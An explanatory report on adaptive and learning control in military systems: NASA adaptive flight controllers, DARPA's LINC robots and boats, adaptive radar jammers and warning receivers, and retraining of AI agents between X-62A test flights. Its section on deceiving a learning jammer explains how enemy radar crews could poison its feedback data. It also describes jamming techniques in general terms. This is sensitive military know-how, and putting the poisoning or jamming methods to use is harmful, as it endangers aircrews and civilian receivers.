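In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported mixed results from the locked-tail test. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, a task that requires constant small corrections, with the network on and then off. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but it came with a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses get out of step and reinforce each other.

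The scalar proof helps explain how a stable controller can still be hard to fly. It assumes that r is a bounded command from outside, but a pilot in formation chooses r by watching what the aircraft does. The pilot and the controller are also both adapting to the damage and correcting the same error. A test report would need to rate pitch and roll separately, since an average could hide a loss in one if the other improved.

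NASA also flew adaptive controllers with a much smaller role. One project tested a deliberately simple controller to find out whether traditional flight-qualification methods could cover it. Another prepared a controller for the Space Launch System, NASA's large rocket. A fixed-gain controller provides basic control, and the adaptive part raises that controller's gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when unwanted oscillation appears. In 2013 an F/A-18 fighter flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories to test the system. NASA justified the added complexity with a review of launch failures between 1990 and 2002. Advanced guidance and control might have reduced the harm in over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction.

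### Learning to fly in the air

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project gave the software a larger role. Normally, engineers spend months measuring a new aircraft in wind tunnels and test flights, then design a controller from the results. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes a drone that builds its aerodynamic model during the flight. The initial model may be little more than a guess, so the controller has to keep the drone stable while the model improves.

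An adaptive controller quickly compensates for differences between the model and the aircraft's actual motion. The modelling program works more slowly, fitting new equations to the flight data, and the main controller then switches to the improved model. Snyder and colleagues say that conventional adaptive controllers, the type in the scalar example, lose their robustness guarantees if they adapt too quickly. Their alternative, L1 adaptive control, filters the commands so that estimates can change rapidly, as they may need to after sudden damage, without sending every rapid change to the control surfaces.

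The modelling program needs the aircraft to move, for the same reason that the estimate in the scalar example stopped at 3. The software adds small, overlapping waves to the control commands, each with its own pattern so that the program can separate their effects. But the controller suppresses unwanted motion, and in simulation, suppressing too much made the model harder to learn. On a military aircraft, these deliberate movements would also occur during missions, when the crew might prefer steady flight.

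Frequent updates can cause instability too, even if each model would be stable on its own. Snyder and colleagues handle this with a minimum time between switches. In their proof, a quantity like V may jump by a factor of up to μ when the model changes, and then decays at a rate of at least λ. The jumps cannot accumulate if the time between switches is longer than

ln(μ)/λ

with some margin added. If a switch can double the quantity and it decays at a rate of 0.5 per second, the system must wait at least 1.4 seconds before switching again. An inspector could check this condition from a flight log. It is harder to check the proof's other main assumption, that the unknown parts of the aircraft's behaviour stay within bounds fixed in advance, because damage might take them outside.

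NASA's Langley Research Center tested the scheme on a small fixed-wing drone, and Snyder and colleagues report that the flights validated it. The drone flew itself back and forth between two points. A safety pilot handled take-off and landing by radio control, and flew the drone through various conditions, including stalls, before engaging the autonomous mode. While the pilot was in command, the radio signals went straight to the control surfaces, bypassing the learning controller. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since sponsored trials of related methods on ground vehicles and boats. A combat drone out of radio contact would have no safety pilot, so it would need an automatic fallback to take over if the learned model was wrong.

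## Vehicles that relearn control after damage: DARPA's LINC programme

NASA's Learn-to-Fly drone began with a poor model of itself and improved it in flight. Battle damage can suddenly make an accurate model of a vehicle inaccurate. In 2021 DARPA announced the Learning Introspective Control programme (LINC) to deal with this problem in ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and other robots.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), describes three tasks for the onboard software. It should continually compare the vehicle's behaviour with a learned model, and update the control law when the difference threatens stability or control. It should also tell the operator what the vehicle can still do safely, for instance that turning the steering wheel 90 degrees will still produce a controllable turn. Programme manager John-Francis Mergen said in DARPA's *Enabling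 Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021) that a system should "figure out what is still feasible, alert the operator, and then help them operate". The X-15 did not keep its pilot informed in this way, since nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that his steering rockets were off.

DARPA intended LINC to handle modifications as well as damage. For example, a radar dish bolted to a truck raises the truck's centre of gravity and catches the wind, so the truck may tip over in a turn that used to be safe.

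According to the call, exhaustive training in advance does not help with changes that nobody anticipated, and model reference adaptive control, the method in the X-15 section's scalar example, adapts slowly and does not distinguish a faulty vehicle from a faulty sensor. If a sensor fails, the controller may adapt to false readings and damage the vehicle.

### What MAGIC-VFM changes and what stays fixed

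One LINC team came from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). It worked with the GVR-BOT, a small tracked robot of a type that the US military has bought in the thousands. Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICVFM*, describe the team's controller, which predicts the robot's motion with

v′ = Av + (B + Φθ)u

v is the robot's forward speed and turning rate, v′ is how fast they are changing, and u is the set of commands to the tracks. A and B describe the robot under normal conditions, and Φθ is a correction for slippery ground or damage. Φ depends on the robot's speed and what the ground looks like, and θ is a list of four numbers.

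The team prepared Φ before the robot went into use:

1. They drove the robot by remote control for 20 minutes on slopes at JPL and recorded its motion and camera images.
2. DINO, an existing image model with 21 million parameters, turned each image into a list of features.
3. A small neural network learned to turn those features and the robot's speed into Φ. The training program cut the drives into short windows, found the best θ for each, and adjusted the network until these fits were accurate.

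On the move, the robot repeats another cycle 20 times a second:

1. DINO and the small network turn the latest image into a new Φ.
2. The controller uses Φ and its current estimate of θ to calculate the commands that should produce the desired speed.
3. It measures how the robot actually moved and updates the estimate.

The update reduces both the gap between predicted and measured motion and the gap between desired and actual speed. It also pulls θ slightly towards zero, so that older data gradually loses influence.

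DINO, the small network, A, B and the update equations all stay fixed. Only the four numbers change, together with the gains that set how fast they change. However, Lupu and colleagues point out that θ can be seen as the last layer of the network. A rule against changing a network's weights during use might therefore forbid or permit this controller, depending on whether the developer counts θ as part of the network.

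The controller adjusts the same four numbers to compensate for mud, a worn motor or a slipping track, and never classifies the robot as damaged. This makes the method flexible, but a mechanic can learn little from it about what is wrong. The team's proof shows only that the errors shrink quickly to within a certain distance of zero, and it assumes that sensor noise is bounded and θ changes slowly.

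Two experiments measured how far the robot typically strayed from its planned path. In one, on the slopes, it drove from flagstones onto loose ground. In the other, indoors, it drove figures of eight while software intermittently cut the right track's speed by 70%.

| Test | No adaptation | θ adapts, Φ constant | θ adapts, Φ uses the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | – | 13.0 cm | 6.1 cm |
| Weakened track | 10.2 cm | 7.9 cm | 7.0 cm |

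The camera helped most on the slopes, where changes in the ground were visible before they affected the vehicle. A weakened track is not visible beforehand, and in that case most of the improvement came from the four numbers.

Adaptation cannot restore capacity that the vehicle has lost. If both tracks run at 60% of the commanded speed, the controller must command 1.67 metres per second to travel at 1 metre per second. That is within the robot's top speed of 2. If they run at 30%, it would have to command 3.3, which no value of θ makes possible, so the robot needs a slower plan.

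Another part of the software produces that plan. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Spectral Expansion for Planning with Dynamical Systems* (Riviere, Lathrop and Chung, 2024) describes a planner that takes the controller's latest estimate and searches possible movements over the next 1.6 seconds. It makes a new plan every tenth of a second. In one narrow passage, with less than 5 cm to spare, the robot slowed from 1 to 0.25 metres per second and turned away from the wall without a new command from the driver.

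### The Sandia trials

In 2023, LINC teams tested their systems at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The Caltech and JPL robot faced four exercises, each of which it drove four times:

- a chicane with about 25 cm of space on either side of the robot
- a slippery wooden ramp with patches of carpet, which made the tracks slip unevenly
- a narrowing corridor
- a row of wooden wedges that made the robot bounce and lose traction

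A person drove the vehicle with a joystick. In the chicane, software weakened the tracks without sending the controller any signal of the change. The team used the simpler version of its controller, with a constant Φ, so the trials did not test the camera features.

With the system on, errors in speed and turning rate fell by 19% to 64%, depending on the exercise. In the chicane, the error fell by 42% for forward speed and 19% for turning. But the robot took about 2.5 times as long to complete the chicane, and its recorded times for the four exercises totalled 147 seconds, compared with 89 without the system.

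These percentages probably overstate what adaptation achieved. The error was the gap between the robot's motion and the joystick command when the system was off, but between its motion and the planner's command when the system was on, and the planner commanded slower movements that the robot could perform. If errors were proportional to speed, driving 2.5 times more slowly would alone cut them by 60%, more than the 42% measured in the chicane. On the wedges, some of the error recorded without the system came from software that misestimated the robot's speed when it was jolted. The figure-of-eight test is better evidence for adaptation because every controller had to follow the same path.

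The safety results are for the whole system. Riviere and colleagues had a professional driver try to force accidents on a similar circuit while the software changed the motors' limits. Without assistance, the driver had six collisions or tip-overs. With assistance, the only accident was a collision that happened while the system was off by mistake. These results come from one selected run with a driver who was trying to crash, so they are a poor guide to the normal accident rate, but they are good evidence that the planner can override a dangerous command.

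A soldier might not always want the planner to put safety first, since a driver under fire may prefer scraping a wall at full speed to creeping past it. The planner's developers chose to prioritise safety, and anyone approving such a vehicle would have to examine that choice as well as the adaptation.

Lupu and colleagues also report that, after a brief adjustment, the driver could hardly notice the weakened track. This makes the robot easier to drive but, as with the X-15's gain changer, may hide how little strength the track has left.

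### Keeping two boats apart

Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked on boats with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team began with 1.5-metre boats on the Charles River in spring 2023, according to ASDNews' *Aurora Develops Adaptive Control Architecture* (2023). Aurora Flight Sciences (2024) reported a move to a 5-metre boat for LINC's next phase.

In late 2025 the team used one boat of each size to imitate two ships transferring supplies at sea, which requires the ships to hold a constant position relative to each other. The trial added wind, thruster failures and a simulated Venturi effect, in which water speeding up between two hulls draws them together. In AI-assisted mode, a person steered and the software compensated for the hazards. In AI-guided mode, the person set the desired speed and position and the software steered.

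| Mode | Time in the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time after a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% |

Aurora Flight Sciences published all of these figures except the 34%, which comes from the trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology. Time outside the safe zone fell from 37% to 6%, which would matter a lot beside a tanker. But Aurora's announcement doesn't give the number of runs or operators. If one person did the manual runs first, for example, practice could explain part of the improvement.

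The trial also had no ordinary autopilot for comparison. A computer may hold a boat in position better than a person even if it learns nothing, so the 94% could be due as much to automation as to adaptation. Earlier tests on the river fill some of this gap. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (Mahesh, Paine and colleagues, 2024) compared an adaptive controller with a PID controller, a standard type that corrects errors by a fixed rule. Under disturbances such as thruster failures and added drag, the adaptive controller's position error was 45% to 81% lower. The adaptive controller was a model reference adaptive controller, the type that DARPA's call had criticised, added to a conventional fixed controller.

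### A current picture of the boat's limits

A controller can do its best and still be too weak for the conditions. The same team therefore wrote a separate program that predicts where the boat could end up:

1. An estimator compares the boat's recent motion with its reference model and works out how far, and with what uncertainty, disturbances are pushing it off course.
2. The program calculates bounds on all the positions the boat could then reach over a short period. This is called the reachable set.
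3. It checks whether the set overlaps the shore or another vessel.

For example, suppose a boat is 4 metres from a supply ship and, despite the controller's efforts, is estimated to be drifting towards it at 0.15 to 0.25 metres per second. It will drift 1.5 to 2.5 metres in ten seconds, so it is safe for now. If a thruster fails and the estimate rises to between 0.3 and 0.5 metres per second, the boat could drift as far as 5 metres in that time. The reachable set now includes the supply ship, and the program can show a supervisor the danger before the boat hits it.

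Older methods need the set of possible disturbances to be specified in advance. Mahesh and colleagues explain that, for a long voyage, this set would have to be so large that the predictions would always be based on the worst case. A boat that relied on them might never be allowed near another ship. Estimating the disturbance as it happens keeps the set small enough to be useful.

The set is only as accurate as the latest estimate. If a second thruster fails just after the calculation, the boat may leave the predicted area before the estimator updates. The set also predicts the boat's movement only under its present controller, so it can show an operator that a collision is possible but not, by itself, which manoeuvre would prevent one.

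### The robot that used the wind

DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) gives no data for LINC's best-known result. It reports that high winds at Sandia damaged a robot's treads, and that the robot then positioned its body like a sail so the wind helped push it up a slope to the end of the course. DARPA counted this among the "pleasant surprises" of the trials.

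Wind could plausibly affect how a GVR-BOT moves. The robot weighs about 9 kg without batteries, and its side measures 68 by 18 cm. A gale of 20 metres per second would push on that side with a force of roughly 30 newtons, about a third of the robot's weight without batteries.

It is less clear how the robot came to do this. A planner that keeps trying movements and favours those that make progress could settle on such a position without any rule about wind. But a damaged tread can also turn a robot sideways by accident, and a human driver may have helped. DARPA doesn't name the team, but if the robot used a controller like MAGIC, the software did not model wind. Its correction only multiplies the track commands, so it would have treated a push from behind as tracks working unusually well.

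If the account is right, the robot did just what DARPA wanted. It finished the course despite damage that might have prevented it from doing so, using a response that nobody had programmed or trained. A vehicle limited to prepared responses would probably have stopped on the slope.

A tester could report that the robot climbs the slope with damaged treads, but this would be true only in a strong wind from the right direction. If the wind dropped, the robot could slide back. Standing sideways on a slope also makes a vehicle easier to tip over, and a larger one might expose its thinner side armour to the enemy. No test plan would have included these cases, because nobody expected the behaviour that leads to them.

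Testers could instead measure how reliably a vehicle recovers from damage that its developers have not seen. DARPA's plan partly did this. Teams learned the dimensions of the course before each exercise but not before the test at the end of a phase, and organisers could shift loads or disable sensors along the way. But measuring reliability takes many runs. If a robot completes four runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of damage tested.

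### Towards larger vehicles

DARPA planned LINC as a 48-month programme in three phases, with up to $24 million for the part that learns control. The programme was to move from the robots to something like an electric pick-up truck, and then to a military system chosen with the Army and Navy. Aurora planned another demonstration for summer 2026. DARPA's web page for the programme, *LINC*, reports no transfer to any armed service. Mahesh and colleagues note that commercial vessels have not widely adopted adaptive control either.

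Research on the tracked robot has continued at Caltech and JPL. In *Statistical Learning of Contractive Dynamical Representations for Composite Adaptive Control*, Kim, Brenes and colleagues (2026) loaded the robot with a tank of sloshing liquid and a pendulum. MAGIC adjusts its four numbers after a disturbance appears, which is too late for liquid that is already swinging back. The new controller learns in advance how the robot's manoeuvres set the load in motion, predicts the load's next push, and corrects the prediction with measurements. Kim and colleagues report better tracking than with versions that assume disturbances fade at a fixed rate.

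This approach is closer to training in advance, which DARPA had said was no use against unanticipated changes. It suits a fuel truck because engineers can study the load before the truck leaves the depot. If a bullet hole drained half the tank, the network would still predict the motion of the original load, and the controller would have to use its measurements to correct the error.

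## Jammers and radar warning receivers that adapt to unknown radars

The robots and boats in DARPA's LINC programme could use their own speed and position to measure whether an adjustment had worked. Measuring this is harder for an aircraft that jams an enemy radar, because the result appears on a screen in the enemy's control cabin.

A radar warning receiver picks up radar signals and alerts the crew to the dangerous ones. A jammer transmits signals that hide the aircraft or mislead the radar. Both have traditionally relied on a mission data file that technicians load before take-off, which lists known radars by features such as frequency and pulse pattern. When the equipment finds a match in flight, it gives the warning or transmits the response stored for that radar.

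Many of these responses are quite specific. Some modern jammers record a radar's pulse and send back an altered copy. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, with each microsecond representing 150 metres, so a copy delayed by 10 microseconds looks like an aircraft 1.5 km farther away. In one common technique, the jammer starts with no delay and gradually increases it, which draws the radar's tracking away from the real aircraft. The radar may reject a false target that moves too abruptly, and the limit depends on the radar's software.

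This worked reasonably well when changing a radar's signals meant changing its hardware. Operators of a software-defined radar can load new signals as an update, and the library entry then no longer matches. According to The National Interest's *Revealed* (2016), Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, told a congressional subcommittee that aircraft had no protection against an unfamiliar signal for months or sometimes years, until a surveillance aircraft had recorded it and a laboratory had worked out a response. Specialist officers on two types of US jamming aircraft could analyse an unknown signal and improvise, but the result depended on the individual officer's skill.

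### The adaptive loop

In its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC), DARPA set out to automate that improvisation. DARPA lists four tasks for the software, and repeating them makes a loop:

1. **Separate.** Isolate the unknown radar's signal from all the hostile, friendly and neutral signals around it.
2. **Characterise.** Work out what threat the radar poses. For example, a radar that illuminates the aircraft many times a second is probably tracking it, whereas one that sweeps past every ten seconds is probably still searching.
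3. **Respond.** Produce and transmit a signal intended to have a particular effect on the radar.
4. **Judge.** Estimate from the radar's observable behaviour whether the response worked, then keep it or try another.

The fourth step is the "score" in the improvement loop, and it is much weaker evidence than a coding agent gets from a software test. If a radar stops tracking and goes back to searching, the jamming may have worked, but the crew may also have passed the target to another radar or switched modes to avoid an anti-radar missile.

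Some invented figures show how much doubt this leaves. Say that a technique has a 50% chance of working, that the radar returns to searching 80% of the time when it works, and that it does so 30% of the time anyway. If the radar returns to searching, the probability that the technique worked is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

Reaching 95% requires three such observations in a row, and they must be independent. Observations of three radar crews following the same drill would not be independent. The aircraft may also lack the time for three attempts if a missile is already on its way.

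### From DARPA to the F/A-18

Public descriptions of ARC differ on what the third step involves. Prabhakar told Congress that the software would learn what the enemy's radar was doing and "on-the-fly create a new jamming profile". DARPA's summary likewise refers to synthesising countermeasures. *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, an article from the defence electronics association AFCEA, describes technology that will "deduce the right countermeasures in the moment". This wording could mean only that the system picks the best technique from those engineers have already written.

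Software that picks from prepared jamming techniques is much easier to test than software that builds its own signals. If there are 50 prepared techniques, a test range can measure each one, including its effect on friendly radios, and only the pairing of technique and radar is new. If the software builds a signal from eight settings with ten possible values each, there are 100 million possible signals, and nearly all of them would be transmitted for the first time in combat.

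The Navy took up ARC for the F/A-18 fighter. Shephard Media's *US Navy looks to defeat enemy radars with AI* dates DARPA's programme to 2013 and says the Navy chose a suite from the contractor Leidos that would detect, "and possibly jam", radars missing from the library. The contracts show slow and fairly conventional engineering. Defense Daily reports $11.6 million from the 2019 budget for Leidos to define what adding ARC to the aircraft would require. According to AFCEA's *Leidos is Continuing Work on Adaptive Radar Countermeasure Solutions*, a later $58.9 million paid for developing the software and integrating it with the ALQ-214A, the F/A-18's jammer.

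Leidos also received a small award for "threat radar model development", listed in HigherGov's *ALQ-214* (2022). Simulated radars of this kind allow far more trials than a test range, but ARC is meant to deal with radars that nobody has described.

NAVAIR's *ARC Bootloader* (2023), a notice from the Navy's aircraft procurement command, records a $1.2 million award to put ARC's bootloader into US and Australian ALQ-214A jammers already in production. A bootloader is normally a small program that starts or installs other software, so the award doesn't show that the jammers had ARC's adaptive functions. In January 2025, NAVAIR's *Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) F/A-18 Software Suite* (2025) announced that the Navy intended to pay Leidos for further integration until fiscal 2027, including any changes that government testing shows are needed. These notices are good evidence that the Navy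 wants ARC on the F/A-18 and is testing it, but they don't show that any squadron has it in service.

### CADS on the F-16

Raytheon's Containerized Algorithm Deployment System (CADS), which some reports call the *Cognitive* Algorithm Deployment System, has got further with a narrower task. It is a plug-in card for the ALR-69A, a radar warning receiver that the US and its allies use on more than 600 older aircraft. RTX (2025), Raytheon's parent company, announced that CADS had flown on an F-16 near Tucson, Arizona, in December 2024, after earlier flights on the company's own test aircraft. The AI carries out the first two steps of the loop, sensing and identifying signals, and then ranks the threats by urgency, but it does not jam.

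CADS also leaves the old library in place. DefenseScoop's *Raytheon ready to add AI-enabled radar warning receiver to fighter jets* (2025) quotes Michael Baladjanian, a Raytheon vice president, as saying that CADS works in parallel with the existing equipment. If a crew faced a hundred signals at once, the software would show which mattered most. By then Raytheon had completed six laboratory tests and five flight tests.

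A frozen model can analyse a signal it was not trained on, so "real-time" analysis does not imply learning. The public accounts of CADS describe models that engineers load before a flight, and nothing in them suggests that the weights change in the air. In Breaking Defense's *New plug-and-play AI can protect pilots of non-stealth planes*, Baladjanian said that his team had taken less than a day to integrate three algorithms in its laboratory, one each from another part of Raytheon, Georgia Tech and a small company called Vadum. CADS is therefore best understood as a frozen system whose models are easy to replace, although a replacement that takes a day to install could take far longer to test.

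Deepwave (2026), which makes the computing hardware, announced in March 2026 that it had delivered the first low-rate production units and that the Air National Guard had already deployed CADS on its F-16s. Deepwave has a commercial interest in the deployment claim, though its announcement also quotes an Air Force officer praising the partnership.

Neither Raytheon nor Deepwave gave error rates in these announcements, so it is hard to judge how useful the system is. Suppose a receiver picks up 100 unfamiliar signals, one of which is from a missile radar. If the software recognises 95% of missile radars and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, it will probably detect the missile radar but also raise about five false alarms. After several false alarms, a pilot may be slow to react to a real one. A buyer would need to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, both measured on radars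 that the developers had kept out of training.

### Angry Kitten and its engineers

By contrast, the designers of the Angry Kitten jamming pod at the Georgia Tech Research Institute originally wanted it to complete the whole adaptation loop alone, but in practice people have done the adapting. According to Tegler's article in a trade magazine, the engineer Stan Sutphin said in 2013 that the pod would assess how well its jamming was working and change its approach within seconds, because there would be "no time for human input".

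The Air Force instead used the pod to imitate enemy jammers in training, then began testing it as a weapon. The pod flew 30 sorties in a two-week trial at China Lake, California, in April 2022. Engineers had checked its mission data files in a laboratory beforehand. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that programmers rewrote the files overnight after seeing how the pod had performed against each threat, and that the next day's flights confirmed the improvements.

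Later tests shortened the interval. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* describes flights on a C-130 transport, which has room for the engineers. Chris Culver, one of those involved, said they were changing techniques during the flight, "pushing updates to the pod, seeing the change in real-time". In a 2026 exercise, the test centre also worked on sending updates by satellite. The centre said in a release that this reduced a process of several days to "near-real-time between sorties" (quoted in Trevithick, 2026, *Angry Kitten Jamming Pod Testing On HC-130J Focuses On Receiving Threat Updates*).

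These tests are good evidence that people can reprogram a jammer quickly. But the engineers on the C-130 used feedback from range control, whose staff can find out how the jamming affected the simulated threats. In a war, no one would supply that feedback for the fourth step of the loop, whether engineers or software were making the changes. In April 2026, Trevithick still called a jammer that adapts by itself mid-mission the "holy grail" of the field.

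### Drones that reroute one another

In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test with Shield AI in which drones responded to unknown threats without human intervention. One drone carried L3Harris's electronic warfare equipment and Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind. The drones detected and characterised the threat signals and shared the data over a network. Hivemind then sent the drones behind them through a safer area.

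The drones changed their routes during the test, but the company doesn't claim that the rules they followed changed. A fixed program that steers around any reported threat would behave the same way. In April, L3Harris (2026) described a US Army experiment in which several drones located radio emitters, combined their data and jammed the emitters. Neither announcement describes a jammer that learned from the result or gives the number of flights or errors.

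### Claims from the war with Iran

Larger claims have been made about the 2026 combat over Iran. Ben Kimon (2026), in *The electronic warfare personnel who 'opened' the skies of Iran*, writes that Israeli systems combining algorithms and AI neutralised enemy radars and "took command of the cockpit in place of the pilot". The head of electronic warfare at the defence ministry's research directorate told Ben Kimon that the systems had saved lives. The official is well placed to know, but he was speaking as his team was about to receive a national prize. He also didn't describe a system that learned during a mission, and the AI in a jammer can be a classifier that doesn't change during use.

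The US evidence is even thinner. Central Command released a photograph of an F-16 carrying the Angry Kitten pod during Operation Epic Fury. Trevithick treats this as the pod's combat debut, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says only that it may have been used in combat. The Navy's account, reposted in Soldier Systems Daily's *Angry Kitten*, says that when an enemy changes its radar tactics, government programmers can update the pod's response in days.

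The Navy's newest jamming pod, the Next Generation Jammer, is also a poor candidate for such a claim. FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) found the pod matched or beat the old one on test ranges but was "not suitable" for operational missions, mainly because of reliability problems. DOT&E's *F/A-18E/F & EA-18G* describes the Navy as still testing the pod. Official documents therefore support claims of AI use and quick reprogramming, but not the claim that a jammer learned for itself over Iran.

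### Deceiving a learning jammer

If such a jammer does enter service, an enemy could poison its data without any access to its software.

A radar crew could mislead a jammer that tallies how often each technique seems to work. Suppose technique A actually works 70% of the time and technique B 40%. When A succeeds, the crew loses the aircraft, but half the time it keeps the beam pointed roughly the same way and transmits as if it were still tracking. A then appears to work only 35% of the time, so the jammer switches to B. The crew gives up little by pretending, because it had already lost the target.

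A radar crew gives up more by pretending that a bad jamming technique works, since it may have to forgo a shot. It would lose little by doing this in peacetime, when patrols meet radars whose crews don't intend to fire. A jammer that kept what it learned on those patrols would start a war favouring bad techniques that the enemy had taught it. An enemy could also switch on a cheap transmitter with an unfamiliar signal to see how the jammer responds.

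One aircraft's error could spread to others over a network. In the L3Harris test, the aircraft that followed changed course in response to data about a threat. A few decoy transmitters imitating unknown radars might therefore steer aircraft away from safe routes and onto one that passes a real missile battery. Comparing several sensors would help against a single false reading, but all of them would detect a convincing decoy.

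Possible defences include giving less weight to peacetime observations, requiring several kinds of evidence before the jammer abandons a technique, and erasing what it has learned at the end of each flight. But the jammer was built to adapt to genuine changes, and all of these defences make it slower to do so.

### Harm the jammer can't observe

Radio energy also reaches receivers that nobody meant to jam. The Hudson Institute, a US think tank, points out that walls and boundaries do not easily contain it, and that military uses of the spectrum are hard to separate from civilian ones. Al Jazeera's *من يسيطر على هاتفك؟* (2026), using data from the maritime company Windward, reports that at the start of the war with Iran, interference with satellite navigation or ship-identification signals affected more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf region within 24 hours. One large oil tanker appeared to be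 in six different areas in a day. Nothing suggests that a learning jammer was responsible, so this is evidence of how far ordinary interference can spread.

Learning could make the problem worse because the jammer's score depends on its effect on the enemy radar. Suppose a wider band of frequencies works slightly better but includes a frequency used by a nearby airport. A civilian receiver that only listens sends no signal when it fails, so the jammer would record an improvement. Engineers can forbid the jammer to transmit on listed frequencies, but the list has to be right for each country and cover unintended emissions as well as intended ones.

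### Aircraft with different experience

Two jammers that start with identical software may behave differently after a week in which one flew along a coast and the other over mountains. If they later meet the same radar, one might create false targets while the other transmits noise to hide both aircraft, and the noise could hide the false targets too. A squadron of 20 such aircraft would in effect have 20 versions of the jammer, and testing one would give little information about the others.

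An aircraft could also learn the wrong technique because of another aircraft's jamming. If both jam a radar and it loses track of them, but only the first aircraft's technique had any effect, the second still records a success. It may then rely on a useless technique the next time it flies alone. Pooling the data after each flight would help engineers spot this, and would let them give every aircraft the same update.

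Allies have a related difficulty even when their systems don't learn separately. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns that working together is becoming harder because the US is introducing cognitive and networked electronic warfare systems and other NATO members are not. An allied pilot can't easily plan around a US jammer's signal without knowing what it will be.

### When the library has no answer

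Relying on the stored library is also risky, because a tested response to last year's signal may have no effect on this year's. In the RAND study *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) urge the Air Force to move quickly towards updating mission data files in the theatre of operations and in the air. They say this would require changes to existing policy and to onboard computers and data links.

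If a radar is not in the library, a jammer must use an untested response or go without a prepared one. Air forces have long accepted untested responses from the specialist officers on jamming aircraft, who improvise under pressure. Software could improvise faster, and could do so on fighters with no room for an extra officer. However, an officer can be told that a radar crew is known to bluff or that an airport lies behind the target, and can be asked afterwards why a technique seemed right.

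An air force could limit the risk by having the jammer use its stored response for every radar it recognises and adapt only to the rest. Even then, a bad response can be worse than none, because transmitting gives away the aircraft's presence and some missiles home in on jamming. A commander might reasonably accept that risk for an aircraft that an unknown radar is already tracking, but not for one the radar hasn't found yet.

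## Retraining between missions: the X-62A and drones in Ukraine

Armed forces can avoid some of the risks of learning in flight by changing a system only after it has landed. Angry Kitten's programmers worked this way when they rewrote its files overnight. With a machine-learning model, the cycle has five steps:

1. **Record.** The vehicle stores what its sensors picked up and what its model did in response.
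2. **Retrain.** People label the new data, and a training program adjusts the weights.
3. **Test.** Engineers run the new version in a simulator or on old recordings and compare it with the version in service.
4. **Load.** Technicians install the new version if it passes.
5. **Fly.** The vehicle goes out with its weights frozen and records the next batch of data.

Learning in flight leaves out the third step. The tracked robot from Caltech and JPL revises its four numbers 20 times a second, and nobody can inspect a revision before it affects the tracks. Retraining on the ground produces a single file that engineers can test and reject if necessary. They can't tell what a network will do by reading its weights, so they can catch only the faults that their tests reveal. Retraining on the ground also means the vehicle can't learn from anything new until it returns.

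*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues from the Australian Army's research centre, argues for this approach. They call adaptation during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology, and want updates to reach vehicles within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. Their claim about adaptation is too broad for vehicle control, since the LINC robots adapted while moving. It is more convincing for image recognition, because a drone can measure its own speed but has nobody on board to correct it when it mistakes a tank for a haystack.

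### Dogfights over California

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft or to take commands from an AI agent. DARPA used the aircraft for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that began in 2019 and used dogfighting to test whether pilots could trust AI. The agents learned in simulation, and in August 2020 the best of them beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

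Agents from four developers first flew the real aircraft in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major issues. It mentions "some differences" from the simulated results but doesn't describe them. Small differences can matter, because an agent trained for long enough in a simulator may come to depend on the simulator's errors. If the simulated aircraft has slightly too little drag, for example, the agent may rely on leaving a tight turn faster than the real aircraft can.

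The developers then changed the software between flights. They made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, according to the Air Force's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports three test periods with nearly daily reprogramming. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers made changes overnight and the aircraft flew with those changes the next morning.

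These reports agree, but they seem to rely on the same announcement, so they are not independent confirmation. The line count is also a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining can replace every weight in a network without altering any code, and thousands of edited lines might affect only what the aircraft records.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time. Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights, and an official quoted by The War Zone said the agents had not broken any of the rules for training flights.

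This is good evidence that the flights were safe, but neither account reports who won. Brandon Tseng, who co-founded Shield AI, one of the four developers, told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements. The company's claim presumably rests on simulation, because demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 3,000 engagements without a defeat.

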